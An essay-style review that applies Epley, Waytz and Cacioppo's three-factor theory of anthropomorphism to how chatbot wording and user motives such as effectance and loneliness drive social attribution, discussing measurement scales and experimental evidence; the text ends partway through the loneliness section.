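# Do user motives or output cues drive social attribution to chatbots? Epley's three-factor theory of anthropomorphism applied to chatbot tone

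## Anthropomorphism, chatbot tone and the question of what drives it

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental states such as feelings, wishes and intentions, to things that are not human. People anthropomorphise pets, gods, storms and cars, and they do the same with chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing to produce new text. In 2007, before such chatbots existed, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a general theory of when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. It has three factors, one concerning knowledge and two concerning motivation. Researchers now apply the theory to chatbots, which, unlike most of its older examples, can produce sentences about their own feelings.

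Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has had a bad day because her manager criticised her in front of the team and she missed the last direct train. The chatbot's reply begins, "I know how that feels," and she feels understood.

One explanation for her reaction is that she is alone and would like company, and perhaps she is the sort of person who talks to her car. Another user would have skimmed the same sentence as boilerplate. The other explanation is the text itself. "I know how that feels" is what a friend would write, and its "I" implies a past and an inner life. A reply that opened with tips for managing stress might have left her thinking of the chatbot as a tool. It would be a misreading to file the three-factor theory under the first explanation, even though two of its factors are motives. Seeing why requires careful definitions.

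### An inference about what nobody can observe

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as imbuing the real or imagined behaviour of a nonhuman agent with "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, or emotions". An agent here is anything that seems to act independently, including gods and gadgets. The definition covers inferences about unobservable characteristics but not descriptions of behaviour. For example, "The chatbot feels sorry for me" is an inference, whereas "The chatbot replied in two seconds and used the word 'feels'" is a description. The definition doesn't settle whether an inference is true. Some remarks are hard to classify, since a user who calls a reply kind may mean only that kind people write that way, or may mean that something kind wrote it.

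These inferences also vary in strength, and Epley and his colleagues place them on a continuum. At the weak end is "as if" talk. Someone who says that the printer hates her would deny it if a friend asked her seriously. At the strong end is firm belief, such as a worshipper's conviction that a god is angry, or a user's conviction that a chatbot worries about her between conversations. The two ends differ partly in correction, the adjustment of a first, human-based impression using other knowledge. The user with the bad day could be anywhere on this continuum. She might feel understood for a second and then remember what she is talking to, or she might come back the next night because she thinks it cares. Both responses count as social attribution, which means crediting a chatbot with feelings, intentions, a personality or a relationship to the user, but explaining one is very different from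 explaining the other.

### Human-likeness is a separate matter

Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" inconsistently. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a review of 57 robot studies that found seven definitions, though the most common practice was to give none. Some researchers use the word for what people attribute to a robot and others for the robot's shape, so "an anthropomorphic chatbot" can mean one that writes like a person or one that people treat like a person.

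Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish human-likeness from anthropomorphism. Human-likeness is the degree to which a system has designed elements that mimic human traits, features or behaviour. Anthropomorphism is the psychological process of attribution, whatever the designer intended. Crossing the two gives four outcomes, which can also be applied to chatbots. When a chatbot writes "I know how that feels" and the user infers that it does, design and inference match, and the anthropomorphism is aligned. When a plain booking program crashes and the customer decides that it is sulking, the anthropomorphism is emergent, because it comes from the customer's reasoning far more than from the design. When a user dismisses "I know how that feels", the two are misaligned, because the human-like wording has failed to produce the attribution.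 In the fourth outcome, the program is plain and the user does not attribute human qualities to it.

They conclude from this that what people attribute to a system is evidence of how people interpret it, and only indirectly of how human-like it is. A user may feel understood by text that is not unusually human-like, or feel nothing when reading text full of human-like phrases.

Axelsson and Shevlin make nearly the same distinction, calling the design side anthropomimesis, and add that it matters in practice for assigning responsibility. They hold the designer responsible when an attribution follows from aggressively human-like design. When it comes from a user's idiosyncratic reading, responsibility may lie more with the user, except when the user is a child or cognitively impaired, because a designer should foresee that vulnerability.

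Both papers are mainly about robots, and their shared idea of design needs loosening to fit chatbots. Phillips and de Visser tie human-likeness to elements that somebody intended to mimic humans, such as a robot's eyelashes. But when a chatbot says "I know how that feels", the model generated the sentence, and probably nobody at the company decided on it. Axelsson and Shevlin allow for human-like features that designers build in unconsciously, which fits better. In this looser sense, human-likeness covers any resemblance to humans in a system's design or wording, and an output cue is a feature of the chatbot's text that resembles how people express themselves or relate to others. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples, including first-person pronouns, mental-state verbs as in "I understand", and affective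 language such as "I feel".

### The three factors, and where wording comes in

The cognitive factor is elicited agent knowledge, which is how readily a person thinks of knowledge about humans and applies it to a nonhuman thing. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control the things one deals with. Sociality motivation is the wish for social contact and connection, and the theory predicts that people who lack these will anthropomorphize more.

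Output cues belong primarily to the cognitive factor. The more similar to a human a thing seems, the more readily people think of what they know about humans, and the more that knowledge seems to apply. Perceived similarity is thus one of the theory's variables. Phillips and de Visser place human-like bodies, voices and gestures under this factor, and *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review, does the same with the appearance and behaviour of robots. A phrase such as "I know how that feels" is a verbal counterpart to these cues. The theory therefore predicts that warm wording raises attribution, so a finding that it does would not count against the theory.

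The three-factor theory leaves open what activates its factors. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes it as "deliberately agnostic" on this point, since both interface cues and chronic loneliness can activate them. The cognitive factor depends on the user as well as the text, because people differ in how quickly they draw human comparisons. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes more generally that all three factors vary across individuals and situations.

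A chatbot's behaviour can also affect the user's motives. *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review by Waytz, Gray and colleagues, divides the causes of seeing a mind into characteristics of the perceiver and characteristics of the thing perceived. It puts unpredictable behaviour in the second group, though such behaviour works by arousing the perceiver's need for control. A chatbot that answers the same question differently on two evenings might arouse that need.

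The answerable question is how much motives and cues each contribute to an attribution, and under what conditions, rather than which of two rival theories is right. Suppose that "I know how that feels" made lonely users feel understood but had no effect on anyone else. The effect would then depend on the sentence and the loneliness together, and no single percentage could express each one's share. Suppose instead that the sentence had about the same effect on everybody, with lonely users simply starting higher. The two contributions would then add, and one could measure them separately. Phillips and de Visser lean towards the view that the contributions interact. In their framework, design features affect people's responses through anthropomorphism, and the user's disposition and experience alter the strength of that link. The framework is reasonable, but it still needs quantitative estimates.

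### Where a chatbot's tone comes from

A chatbot's tone has three main sources. The first is training. The model learns from human writing, in which people answer bad news with sentences like "I know how that feels", and developers then train it further on the kinds of reply they prefer, which can make it warmer, more formal or more reserved. The second is the operator's instructions. A company that builds a service on a model can give it standing instructions that users usually do not see and, as Ferrario and colleagues note, can configure a "personality" and a memory. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used only system instructions to make OpenAI's GPT-4o write to some participants with empathy, warmth and social follow-up questions, and to others in a mainly factual, task-oriented way. The third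 is the conversation so far. The model generates each reply from the text that precedes it, so a user who describes a miserable day is more likely to be consoled than one who asks for a train timetable. This makes the user's influence harder to separate from the output's, because the user has written part of the text that the output depends on.

### How researchers measure attribution

Measuring attribution requires studying people, so it takes different methods from counting cues in a chatbot's text. Researchers separate trait measures, which capture a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise, from state measures, which capture a person's judgement about one particular system.

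The best-known trait measure is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, or IDAQ, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced in *Who Sees Human?* The HRI (human-robot interaction) Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists its fifteen items, five each on animals, nature and technology. Respondents rate, for instance, how far the average fish has free will, how far the ocean has consciousness and how far the average computer has a mind of its own. Answers run from 0 to 10, as *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* explains, and fifteen further items on plainer qualities, such as how lethargic the average camera is, control for people who rate everything highly.

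No IDAQ item mentions a chatbot, which is unsurprising given its date. A more serious limitation is that the items require a considered opinion. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts the IDAQ, which requires abstract thinking about whether objects have minds, with a questionnaire on more intuitive reactions, such as the feeling that one's printer is being awkward on purpose. A person can report that mountains have almost no free will and still feel that a chatbot understood them. On the continuum, the IDAQ is therefore better suited to measuring firm belief than "as if" experience.

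The most familiar state scale is Godspeed, a set of questionnaires that Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) assembled in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. To measure anthropomorphism, respondents rate a particular robot between the two ends of five pairs: fake and natural, machinelike and humanlike, unconscious and conscious, artificial and lifelike, moving rigidly and moving elegantly. In the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report, Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how closely the items of a scale agree, was between 0.86 and 0.93, above the usual minimum of 0.7. But agreement among items does not show what they measure. Bartneck and colleagues argued that the scale was valid because experts had developed the original items, and a review of the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) entry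 found neither a factor-structure test nor a validity test in the original paper.

Phillips and de Visser add that the anthropomorphism items mix attribution with appearance. This makes them a flawed measure for chatbots. "Moving elegantly" means nothing for text, and a user who thinks the program writes like a person but has no mind could honestly tick "natural", "humanlike" and "lifelike". Her score would look like anthropomorphism when she had only judged human-likeness, and the definitions are meant to keep the two separate.

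Researchers can also ask people directly about a chatbot's mind. Waytz and colleagues report that people think about minds along two dimensions: experience, which covers sensations and feelings, and agency, which covers making plans and carrying them out. This distinction matters for chatbots because crediting a program with a plan for solving a problem is very different from crediting it with sadness. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. Because any degree counted, that figure includes both hesitant and convinced respondents.

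Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give the best reason for caution. In the first of their two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes with what they knew was a chatbot. Afterwards 68% rated it humanlike, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious on five-point scales. An open question also asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness and 5.5% empathy, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation. One reading is that the rating scale prompted most participants to give an opinion they had never formed. Another is that participants answered the open question with the cues they had noticed and left out their conclusions, just as people don't cite consciousness to explain why a friend seems human. The second reading has some force, so the 0.5% doesn't show that the 75% were insincere, but it does make it hard to assume that they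 all believed the chatbot was conscious.

Observing behaviour avoids some of these problems. Bartneck and colleagues consider it much more reliable than questionnaires, which people fill in after the event and may answer in socially acceptable ways, but they concede that not every inner state shows in behaviour. With chatbots the opposite risk is at least as serious, because behaviour can look social with no attribution behind it. Phillips and de Visser discuss ethopoeia, an old term for responding to a thing as if it were human while knowing that it does not warrant such treatment. For example, a user who types "thank you" to a chatbot may believe that it will be pleased, or may just be polite.

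## Human knowledge and the wish to predict as sources of attribution

The three-factor theory treats anthropomorphism as an ordinary inference, in which people reason about something unfamiliar from what they already know. They guess at a chatbot's feelings much as they would guess at the taste of a fruit they have never tried. A theory of anthropomorphism must explain why people so often reason from what they know about humans, and why they don't stop themselves when they know better.

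### From a sentence to an attribution

Under the account that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo gave in 2007, a user who reads "I know how that feels" after a bad day starts with activation: the sentence brings to mind what she knows about people, for instance that a friend who writes this has probably had such a day too and is sorry about hers. In the correction step, she may remember that a program wrote the sentence and that programs don't have such days, and revise her impression. She then applies whatever impression remains. She may feel understood and reply as she would to the friend, or she may shrug and ask about trains. All of this can happen without her noticing, and two users who react differently may have diverged at any of the three steps.

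Knowledge about humans comes to mind first largely because of how people acquire it. People know firsthand what it is like to be a person, but not what it is like to be a bat or a printer. Children also form concepts of themselves and other people before they understand most other agents. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, point to developmental research in which young children freely explain animals in human terms. They add that this habit weakens only when people learn more about the animals, through direct experience or from their culture. This later knowledge competes with knowledge about humans but doesn't replace it.

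That other knowledge helps only if a person uses it, and using it takes effort. In 2004, Epley and other colleagues found this pattern in the way people judge each other's point of view. Participants started from their own perspective and adjusted only until their estimate seemed plausible, which left it too close to where it began. Time pressure made the error larger, and a reward for accuracy made it smaller. If anthropomorphism works the same way, a user who skims a chatbot's reply for no particular purpose will correct very little. The theory also predicts that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking and do a lot of it, should anthropomorphise less because they are more likely to keep correcting.

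People seem to correct only partly when they attribute human capacities to language models, keeping the cognitive ones and dropping the bodily ones. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to rate how capable large language models are of forty things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.60 for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning, 1.75 for a group they call emotional, and 1.12 for physiological ones.

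Chen and her colleagues raise the rival possibility that people have a looser scheme in which different things have different mixtures of capacities, rather than starting from a human template. Many people already think of animals this way, as able to suffer but not to do everything humans do. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations, because correcting a human template and using an existing nonhuman category would produce much the same pattern. A questionnaire also gives people time to make that correction, which a conversation late in the evening may not.

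### Does human-like wording count as similarity?

Perceived similarity to humans affects both the activation and the application of human knowledge, and the 2007 paper concentrates on similarity in motion and bodily form. Waytz and Morewedge's group has the same focus in its review of the evidence, citing work in which people project beliefs and desires onto things that look and move like humans. A text chatbot has no body and doesn't move, so counting "I know how that feels" as similarity extends the theory.

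The extension seems sound for activation. Until a few years ago, nearly all conversations were with people, so text that replies should bring people to mind at least as reliably as a robot's eyes do. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* similarly explains that people form beliefs about language models quickly because they talk to them through the same cognitive channel they use with each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that conversation can lead people to infer human qualities even when designers have made a system recognisably non-human. Chatbots for children offer a partial test because some take the form of fantasy characters. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* concludes from such cases that coherent conversation is enough to trigger anthropomorphism without human looks. Conversation may not be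 enough on its own, because a fantasy character also has a personality, but a human body does seem to be unnecessary.

The analogy between a robot's humanlike body and a chatbot's humanlike tone gets weaker beyond the activation of human knowledge. A robot's hand only resembles a human hand, whereas "I know how that feels" resembles what a person would write and is also a claim that the writer has feelings. A user who believes the claim may be reasoning from the resemblance or taking the chatbot's word for it. Epley and his colleagues built their theory largely around things that can't describe themselves, so it explains inference from resemblance but not belief based on what a chatbot says about itself.

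People also disagree about what a given phrase implies. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model's dialogue seem conscious, which fits the theory. But the same cue raised attribution in some respondents and lowered it in others. Similarity alone can't explain the decreases, because it would make a more human phrase raise attribution in everyone, though by different amounts. The phrase must also affect some people in another way, perhaps by reminding them that the model learned it from somebody else's writing. So wording is probably a strong trigger for human knowledge, but how much of the resulting impression remains depends on the reader.

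### The wish to understand and predict

Human knowledge is convenient to apply, and the second factor, effectance motivation, gives people a reason to apply it. A person who needs to predict what a thing will do can make sense of it by supposing that it wants something. The psychologist Fritz Heider gave the example of a film of moving geometrical shapes that he made with Marianne Simmel in 1944. Viewed as mere movement, the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items", but it became orderly once the viewer gave the shapes motives. On this view, people should anthropomorphise more when a thing behaves unpredictably and when they have more to gain from predicting it.

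In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo reported two studies of how the wish to predict affects attribution. In one, 132 people filled in a scale measuring their desire for control and then rated two dogs, one of which a separate group had judged less predictable. They credited the less predictable dog with more human qualities, such as a conscious will, and people with a strong desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings. Waytz, Morewedge, Epley, Cacioppo and colleagues later called this evidence inconclusive because the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. The participants also didn't rate any ordinary traits, so the higher scores might reflect a tendency to rate that dog higher on everything.

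The other study, reported again in full as the second of six in the 2010 paper, was about gadgets. Thirty-two people read about thirty robotic devices, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. When its owner presses snooze, Clocky either runs away or jumps on top of her. In the predictable description she programs which it will do, and in the unpredictable description she can't know. Each participant read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the other half. A second group read the reverse, so differences between the gadgets themselves could not produce the result. Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. Gadgets described as unpredictable scored higher on these ratings but lower on attractiveness and efficiency,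 so participants were not just giving better marks to gadgets they liked.

The table gives the main result of each of the six studies. The effect size d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, r is a correlation, and eta squared is a share of the variance.

| Study by Waytz and colleagues | Participants | Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own computer | 49 and 63 | How often it malfunctions | More trouble, more mind | r = 0.52 and 0.34 |
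| 2. Gadgets | 32 | Predictable or unpredictable | 1.69 or 2.02 out of 7 | d = 1.03 |
| 3. Gadgets, in a brain scanner | 23 | Predictable or unpredictable | 1.58 or 2.73 out of 5 | d = 1.36 |
| 4. Answering robot | 55 | Mostly no, mostly yes, or half and half | 1.26, 1.57 or 1.87 out of 5 | r = 0.34 |
| 5. Household robot | 63 | No reward, or pay for correct predictions | 1.65 or 2.20 out of 7 | d = 0.56 |
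| 6. Dog, robot, clock and shapes | 42 | Objective or human-like description | Sense of understanding and predictability: −0.13 or +0.13 (standardised) | eta squared = 0.10 |

In the first study, students marked on a line how often their computer gave trouble and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own, or its own beliefs and desires. The correlations between trouble and these attributions are sizeable, but the paper acknowledges that people with troublesome computers may also own older ones or know less about computers.

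The scanner study addressed a different concern, that people who say a gadget has a mind are only using a figure of speech. Evaluating the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other people's minds. The same region also helps process reward and prediction error, so the gadgets' unpredictability alone could explain the activity. To meet this objection, the researchers looked at which other regions were active in step with it and found a network that earlier work had linked to thinking about minds. That network is also active when people are at rest. The brain data make the figure-of-speech reading less likely but don't rule it out.

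The fourth study is the closest precedent for chatbots because its participants had something like a conversation. Visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to the robot Asimo, which answered at random. It answered yes to five of the questions for some visitors, and to eight or two for others. The robot that said yes five times seemed the least predictable and got the highest ratings for mind, though not reliably higher than the robot that mostly said yes. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that a robot giving nearly the same answer to everything doesn't seem to be listening, whereas one that mixes its answers seems to consider each question. In that case Asimo's answers would have raised attribution as a cue, and the wish for control would have mattered little.

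Only the fifth study varied the motive while keeping the object the same. All participants watched the same six clips of a household robot, each of which stopped before the robot had finished what it was doing. Half of them had to predict the endings and earned a dollar for each correct answer, and this half attributed more of a mind to the robot. This is the paper's best evidence that the wish to predict matters apart from what the object does. However, the paid group also rated the robot somewhat higher on non-mental qualities, and the statistical test did not show that the effect was specific to mental ones.

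The sixth study tested the reverse effect. Participants had to describe two of the four things in human terms and the other two objectively. They felt that they understood and could predict the two they described in human terms better than the others. The study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate.

In every study with a rating scale, the average for the condition with more unpredictability or more motivation stayed below the scale's midpoint, usually well below it, so unpredictability more often moved people from "not at all" to "slightly" than to "yes". The gadget study's d of 1.03 makes the effect sound larger than it was. The gap was a third of a point on a seven-point scale, or about a third of the standard deviation between participants.

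### When the wish to predict should lower anthropomorphism

According to the theory, whether wanting to understand a thing makes it seem more human depends on what else a person knows about it. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo give the example of two people faced with a malfunctioning computer. The novice doesn't know how the machine works, so she draws on what she knows about people, and the more she needs to get it running, the more stubborn or spiteful it seems to her. The same need leads the technician to think more about memory and drivers and less about spite. Waytz and his co-authors add in a footnote that when a thing brings a more applicable concept to mind, effectance motivation may lead people to make sense of it by means other than anthropomorphism.

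This condition also explains an apparent contradiction. In the 2004 work on judging other people, paying participants for accuracy reduced their bias towards their own point of view, whereas in the household robot study it increased anthropomorphism. People know that others see things differently, so payment can motivate them to correct that bias better. Hardly anyone who watched the robot had a serious alternative to a human theory of it, so participants put the extra effort into that theory.

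The theory predicts that users who know how a language model works will attribute less to it, particularly when they have reason to think hard. Errors and erratic answers should raise attribution among users who lack this knowledge. Familiarity should lower attribution, provided it brings the right kind of knowledge. Research on each of these predictions has grown since 2024, and it has supported the theory less well for language models than for gadgets.

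### Does knowing how a model works reduce attribution?

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. Before the 470 participants rated the forty capacities, three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, and a fourth group watched nothing. One video presented language models as machines and explained that they generate text by predicting the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and described talking to one as "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". An earlier write-up of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, gives each group's overall average on the scale from 1 to 7: 2.89 without a video, 2.80 after the machine video, 2.90 after the tool video and 3.37 after the companion video.

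Explaining the mechanism made practically no difference to attribution, while a friendly description raised it. The increase remained when the researchers removed the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers went beyond what the video had told them. In a second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, again only the companion video changed attribution. In the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) likewise reports that framing a news story in computational rather than human terms had no effect among 529 people.

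One defense of the theory is that the machine video told people what they already believed. The group without a video had already rated feelings low, which left little room for a correction to show. This defense is reasonable for feelings but not for thinking, where the average was above the middle of the scale and could easily have fallen. However, it isn't clear that the thinking average should have fallen, because the cognitive items include doing computations and remembering things, and learning about next-word prediction gives people no obvious reason to deny either.

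Another reply is that a five-minute video cannot give people technical expertise. The participants were laypeople by design, and knowledge they had just heard may not come to mind when they need it. Yet the video did have some effect. In the second experiment, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, whose explanations sometimes contradicted themselves. When they did, people who had seen the machine video agreed with Theta's answer 57% of the time, against 62% for participants overall. The video made them a little more wary of the model's output but did not change how much of a mind they attributed to it.

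Even real expertise does not guarantee that people correct an anthropomorphic impression. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, citing its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and most scientists rejected the claim. His case shows that a person can know how a system works and not apply that knowledge to the conversation in front of him. It is only one case, and it became famous because he was unusual among his colleagues, so it can't show that knowledge is useless. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* repeats the philosopher Murray Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation periodically and recall how these systems work. This advice assumes that people can fail to apply what they know, and that correcting the impression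 once is not enough.

The technician stops attributing spite to the computer because his knowledge of drivers predicts its behavior better. But knowing that a language model predicts the next word doesn't tell anyone what that word will be. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents this as an argument for attributing mental states to such models. Thinking of ChatGPT as a helpful and honest assistant with the corresponding beliefs and goals is a good way to predict how it will answer a request. No ordinary user, and probably no engineer, could predict as well from the model's internal arithmetic. If so, the human model is the best one available to nearly everybody, and the theory should predict that technical knowledge has little effect. Still, using a human model to predict replies is compatible with the weak, "as if" end of the continuum, and an engineer who does so can deny that the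 language model feels anything.

These replies defend the theory, but they make it compatible with either result, so neither result tests it. If attribution falls after an explanation, one can say the explanation supplied competing knowledge. If attribution doesn't change, one can say the person didn't apply the knowledge or that it didn't help with prediction. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to measure separately whether a user has the technical knowledge, whether it comes to mind during the conversation, and whether it helps her predict what the chatbot will write. The videos experiment measured none of these.

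### Do errors and unpredictable answers raise it?

The work with Theta also comes closest to testing unpredictability. Each participant saw eight of its answers, of which half were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so that some had both faults, some had one and some had neither. Some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before working through these answers and some afterwards. If faulty behaviour makes people look for a mind, the ratings made afterwards should have been higher.

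Overall, neither cognitive nor emotional ratings changed reliably. Cognitive ratings were lower after the task both among people who had seen the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) and among those who had seen the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). This is easy to understand, since the items included "knowing things" and "reasoning about things", and a model's contradicting itself is evidence against both. The other items, which were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, matter more for the theory and are close to what Waytz and his colleagues asked about gadgets. Using Theta made no detectable difference to ratings on these items.

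However, the experiment had another purpose, and it differs from the Clocky experiment in ways that weaken the comparison. It had no group that saw only sound answers, so the effect of errors can't be separated from the effect of using a model at all. Participants also couldn't recognise many of the errors, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people can't answer. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). They did notice the contradictions, but a contradiction in a paragraph about scuba diving doesn't frustrate anyone's plans, and nobody had to predict what Theta would do next. A user whose chatbot handled a task well on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday is much more like the gadget owner. A fair test would keep the answers equally correct, vary only how consistently the chatbot behaved, and give the user something at stake.

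Evidence from children weakly supports the theory. The review of their chatbot use found that children explain breakdowns in conversation with human stories, as one would expect from people who need an explanation and have only human ones to draw on. The review also describes an opposing proposal by Hong and colleagues. They argue that breakdowns and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) conflict with users' expectations and force them to revise their picture of the system, so users who began by treating it as a companion move towards understanding it as a mechanism.

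The difference between the technician and the novice suggests how both could be right. A child who has no other way to understand a chatbot explains its error in human terms, while a user who partly understands the mechanism uses that knowledge instead. This is speculative, since Hong and colleagues offer only a conceptual framework and the review covers only people under eighteen. If it is correct, averaging over all users could hide an effect of errors, because errors would increase social attribution in some users and reduce it in others.

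### Does heavier use lower it?

The best-known evidence suggests that attribution increases with experience, contrary to what reasoning from children and animals would predict. In Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming's survey of American adults, which produced the 67% figure for consciousness in ChatGPT, attribution was higher among people more familiar with AI systems, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*.

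A later study by Colombatto and Fleming with the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that attribution depends more on which products people use than on how much they use them. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, they asked about 400 people how often they used digital assistants, chatbots and "social AI", meaning systems used for company. Attribution of consciousness to ChatGPT was unrelated to use of assistants or chatbots, but it rose by 4.5 points for each step on a 0-to-7 scale of how often people used social AI. The typical participant had never used social AI, so this relationship depends on a minority. The direction of cause is also open. Months with a companion app may persuade people that ChatGPT is conscious, or people already inclined to see minds in software may be more likely to install companion apps.

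Brief exposure to ChatGPT seems to increase how much mind people perceive in it, by an amount that depends on their propensity to anthropomorphise (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2023, preprint). This does not fit easily with the simple account that contact teaches people a chatbot has no mind. It fits the three-factor theory as a whole better, because a first encounter activates human knowledge immediately and provides almost nothing to correct it.

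Attribution may decline over a longer period. When Chen and colleagues repeated their ratings in August 2025, nine months after the first round, average attribution on the ten capacities common to both rounds had fallen from 3.86 to 3.70. They suggest that growing familiarity may be the reason. Almost all of the fall was in cognitive capacities, which went from 5.58 to 5.22. Ratings of free will, intentions and the rest of that group hardly changed, going from 2.14 to 2.19. The comparison is loose because the two rounds used different people and slightly different screening. If the pattern holds, people who get used to language models become less impressed by their abilities but remain about as inclined as before to credit them with a will.

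A defender of the theory can answer that familiarity is a poor measure of knowledge. People drive for decades without learning how an engine works, and a user can exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot without learning anything about how it produces its replies. She learns instead to get along with it by treating it roughly as a person. The children's review cites work by Göbel and colleagues that fits this answer, in which familiarity and frequent use were associated with higher perceived human-likeness. The review explains this by the predictive model of the chatbot that users build up over time. This evidence is only suggestive, because seeing a chatbot as humanlike is not the same as attributing feelings to it.

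If the answer is right, chatbots reverse the pattern that developmental psychologists found with animals. Children who live with a dog keep discovering things that a person would do and the dog doesn't, whereas people who talk to a chatbot every evening keep finding that it replies much as a person would. Each good reply rewards them slightly for using the human model, so experience strengthens that default instead of correcting it. Colombatto and her colleagues' finding for social AI fits this view, but the absence of any relationship for ordinary chatbots does not, because people who use those also have plenty of practice at conversation. The results may differ because the two groups want different things from the exchange.

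## Loneliness and the wish for company as a source of attribution

Epley's theory calls the wish for company sociality motivation. Someone who opens a companion app late at night usually wants somebody to talk to and has no particular interest in predicting what the program will do. Sociality motivation is probably the factor most people have in mind when they worry about lonely users and chatbots, but the best-known finding about it did not replicate in a study of 885 people.

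Loneliness could lead a person to seek out a chatbot, feel connected to it, or believe that it has a mind, and these effects are easy to confuse. Epley's theory is about the belief. Much of the research on lonely people and chatbots measures how often they use chatbots or how they feel afterwards, but a person can talk to a chatbot every night and feel better for it without believing that it has a mind.

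### Why a lonely person might find a mind

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that a lack of social connection affects attribution through attention and search. A person who is short of company notices social cues more readily, so a friendly phrase that others would skim stands out to her. She also looks harder for something to connect with, and a thing makes a better companion if it has thoughts and feelings. Waytz and colleagues treat thinking about minds as a tool that people use when it serves a goal. They name two basic goals, social connection and understanding and controlling what others do. The user who read "I know how that feels" after her bad day would therefore be more likely to notice the sentence, and she would have a reason to let the impression stand rather than correct it.

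If the motive works this way, it should lead people to attribute friendly traits. Seeing a dog as considerate helps a lonely person feel accompanied in a way that seeing it as spiteful does not, so loneliness should raise ratings of supportive traits but not hostile ones. The wish to predict does not favor friendly traits, since "it hates me" explains a broken computer as well as a kinder attribution would. The wish for company should also grow the longer it goes unmet and fade once the person has had enough, as hunger does.

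Loneliness should lead people to treat objects as companions even when they know better. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island talks to a volleyball as a companion, though he knows it is only a ball. On the theory's continuum, he may never go beyond acting as if it were a person, but his need for company keeps him talking, and learning more about volleyballs wouldn't stop him. By the same reasoning, explaining how a language model works should make the least difference to the loneliest users.

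There is some direct evidence that disconnection changes how people read cues. Powers (2014), in *Social connection modulates perceptions of animacy*, describes experiments with pictures that blend a doll's face and a human face in varying proportions. People who felt disconnected from others needed fewer clearly human features to judge a face as alive. But people judge quickly, by perception, whether a picture looks alive, and chatbot users already know that the chatbot isn't alive, so the result supports the claim about attention better than any claim about belief.

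### Gadgets, gods and pets

The best-known evidence for the motive comes from three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008). In the first, people who scored higher on a short loneliness scale attributed more human qualities to technological gadgets. The researchers found a similar pattern with pets that people knew well. These are correlations, so the other two studies tried to induce loneliness in the laboratory.

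In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, then measured their belief in supernatural beings, reasoning that a god or a guardian angel is also a nonhuman companion. The other experiment used film clips. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* reports that undergraduates watched a scene and tried to empathise with the main character. One group saw *Cast Away*, to make them feel isolated, another saw the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs*, to frighten them, and a third saw the baseball comedy *Major League*. Participants then described a pet by choosing from a list that mixed supportive human traits, such as thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic, with plainer ones, such as energetic or aggressive.

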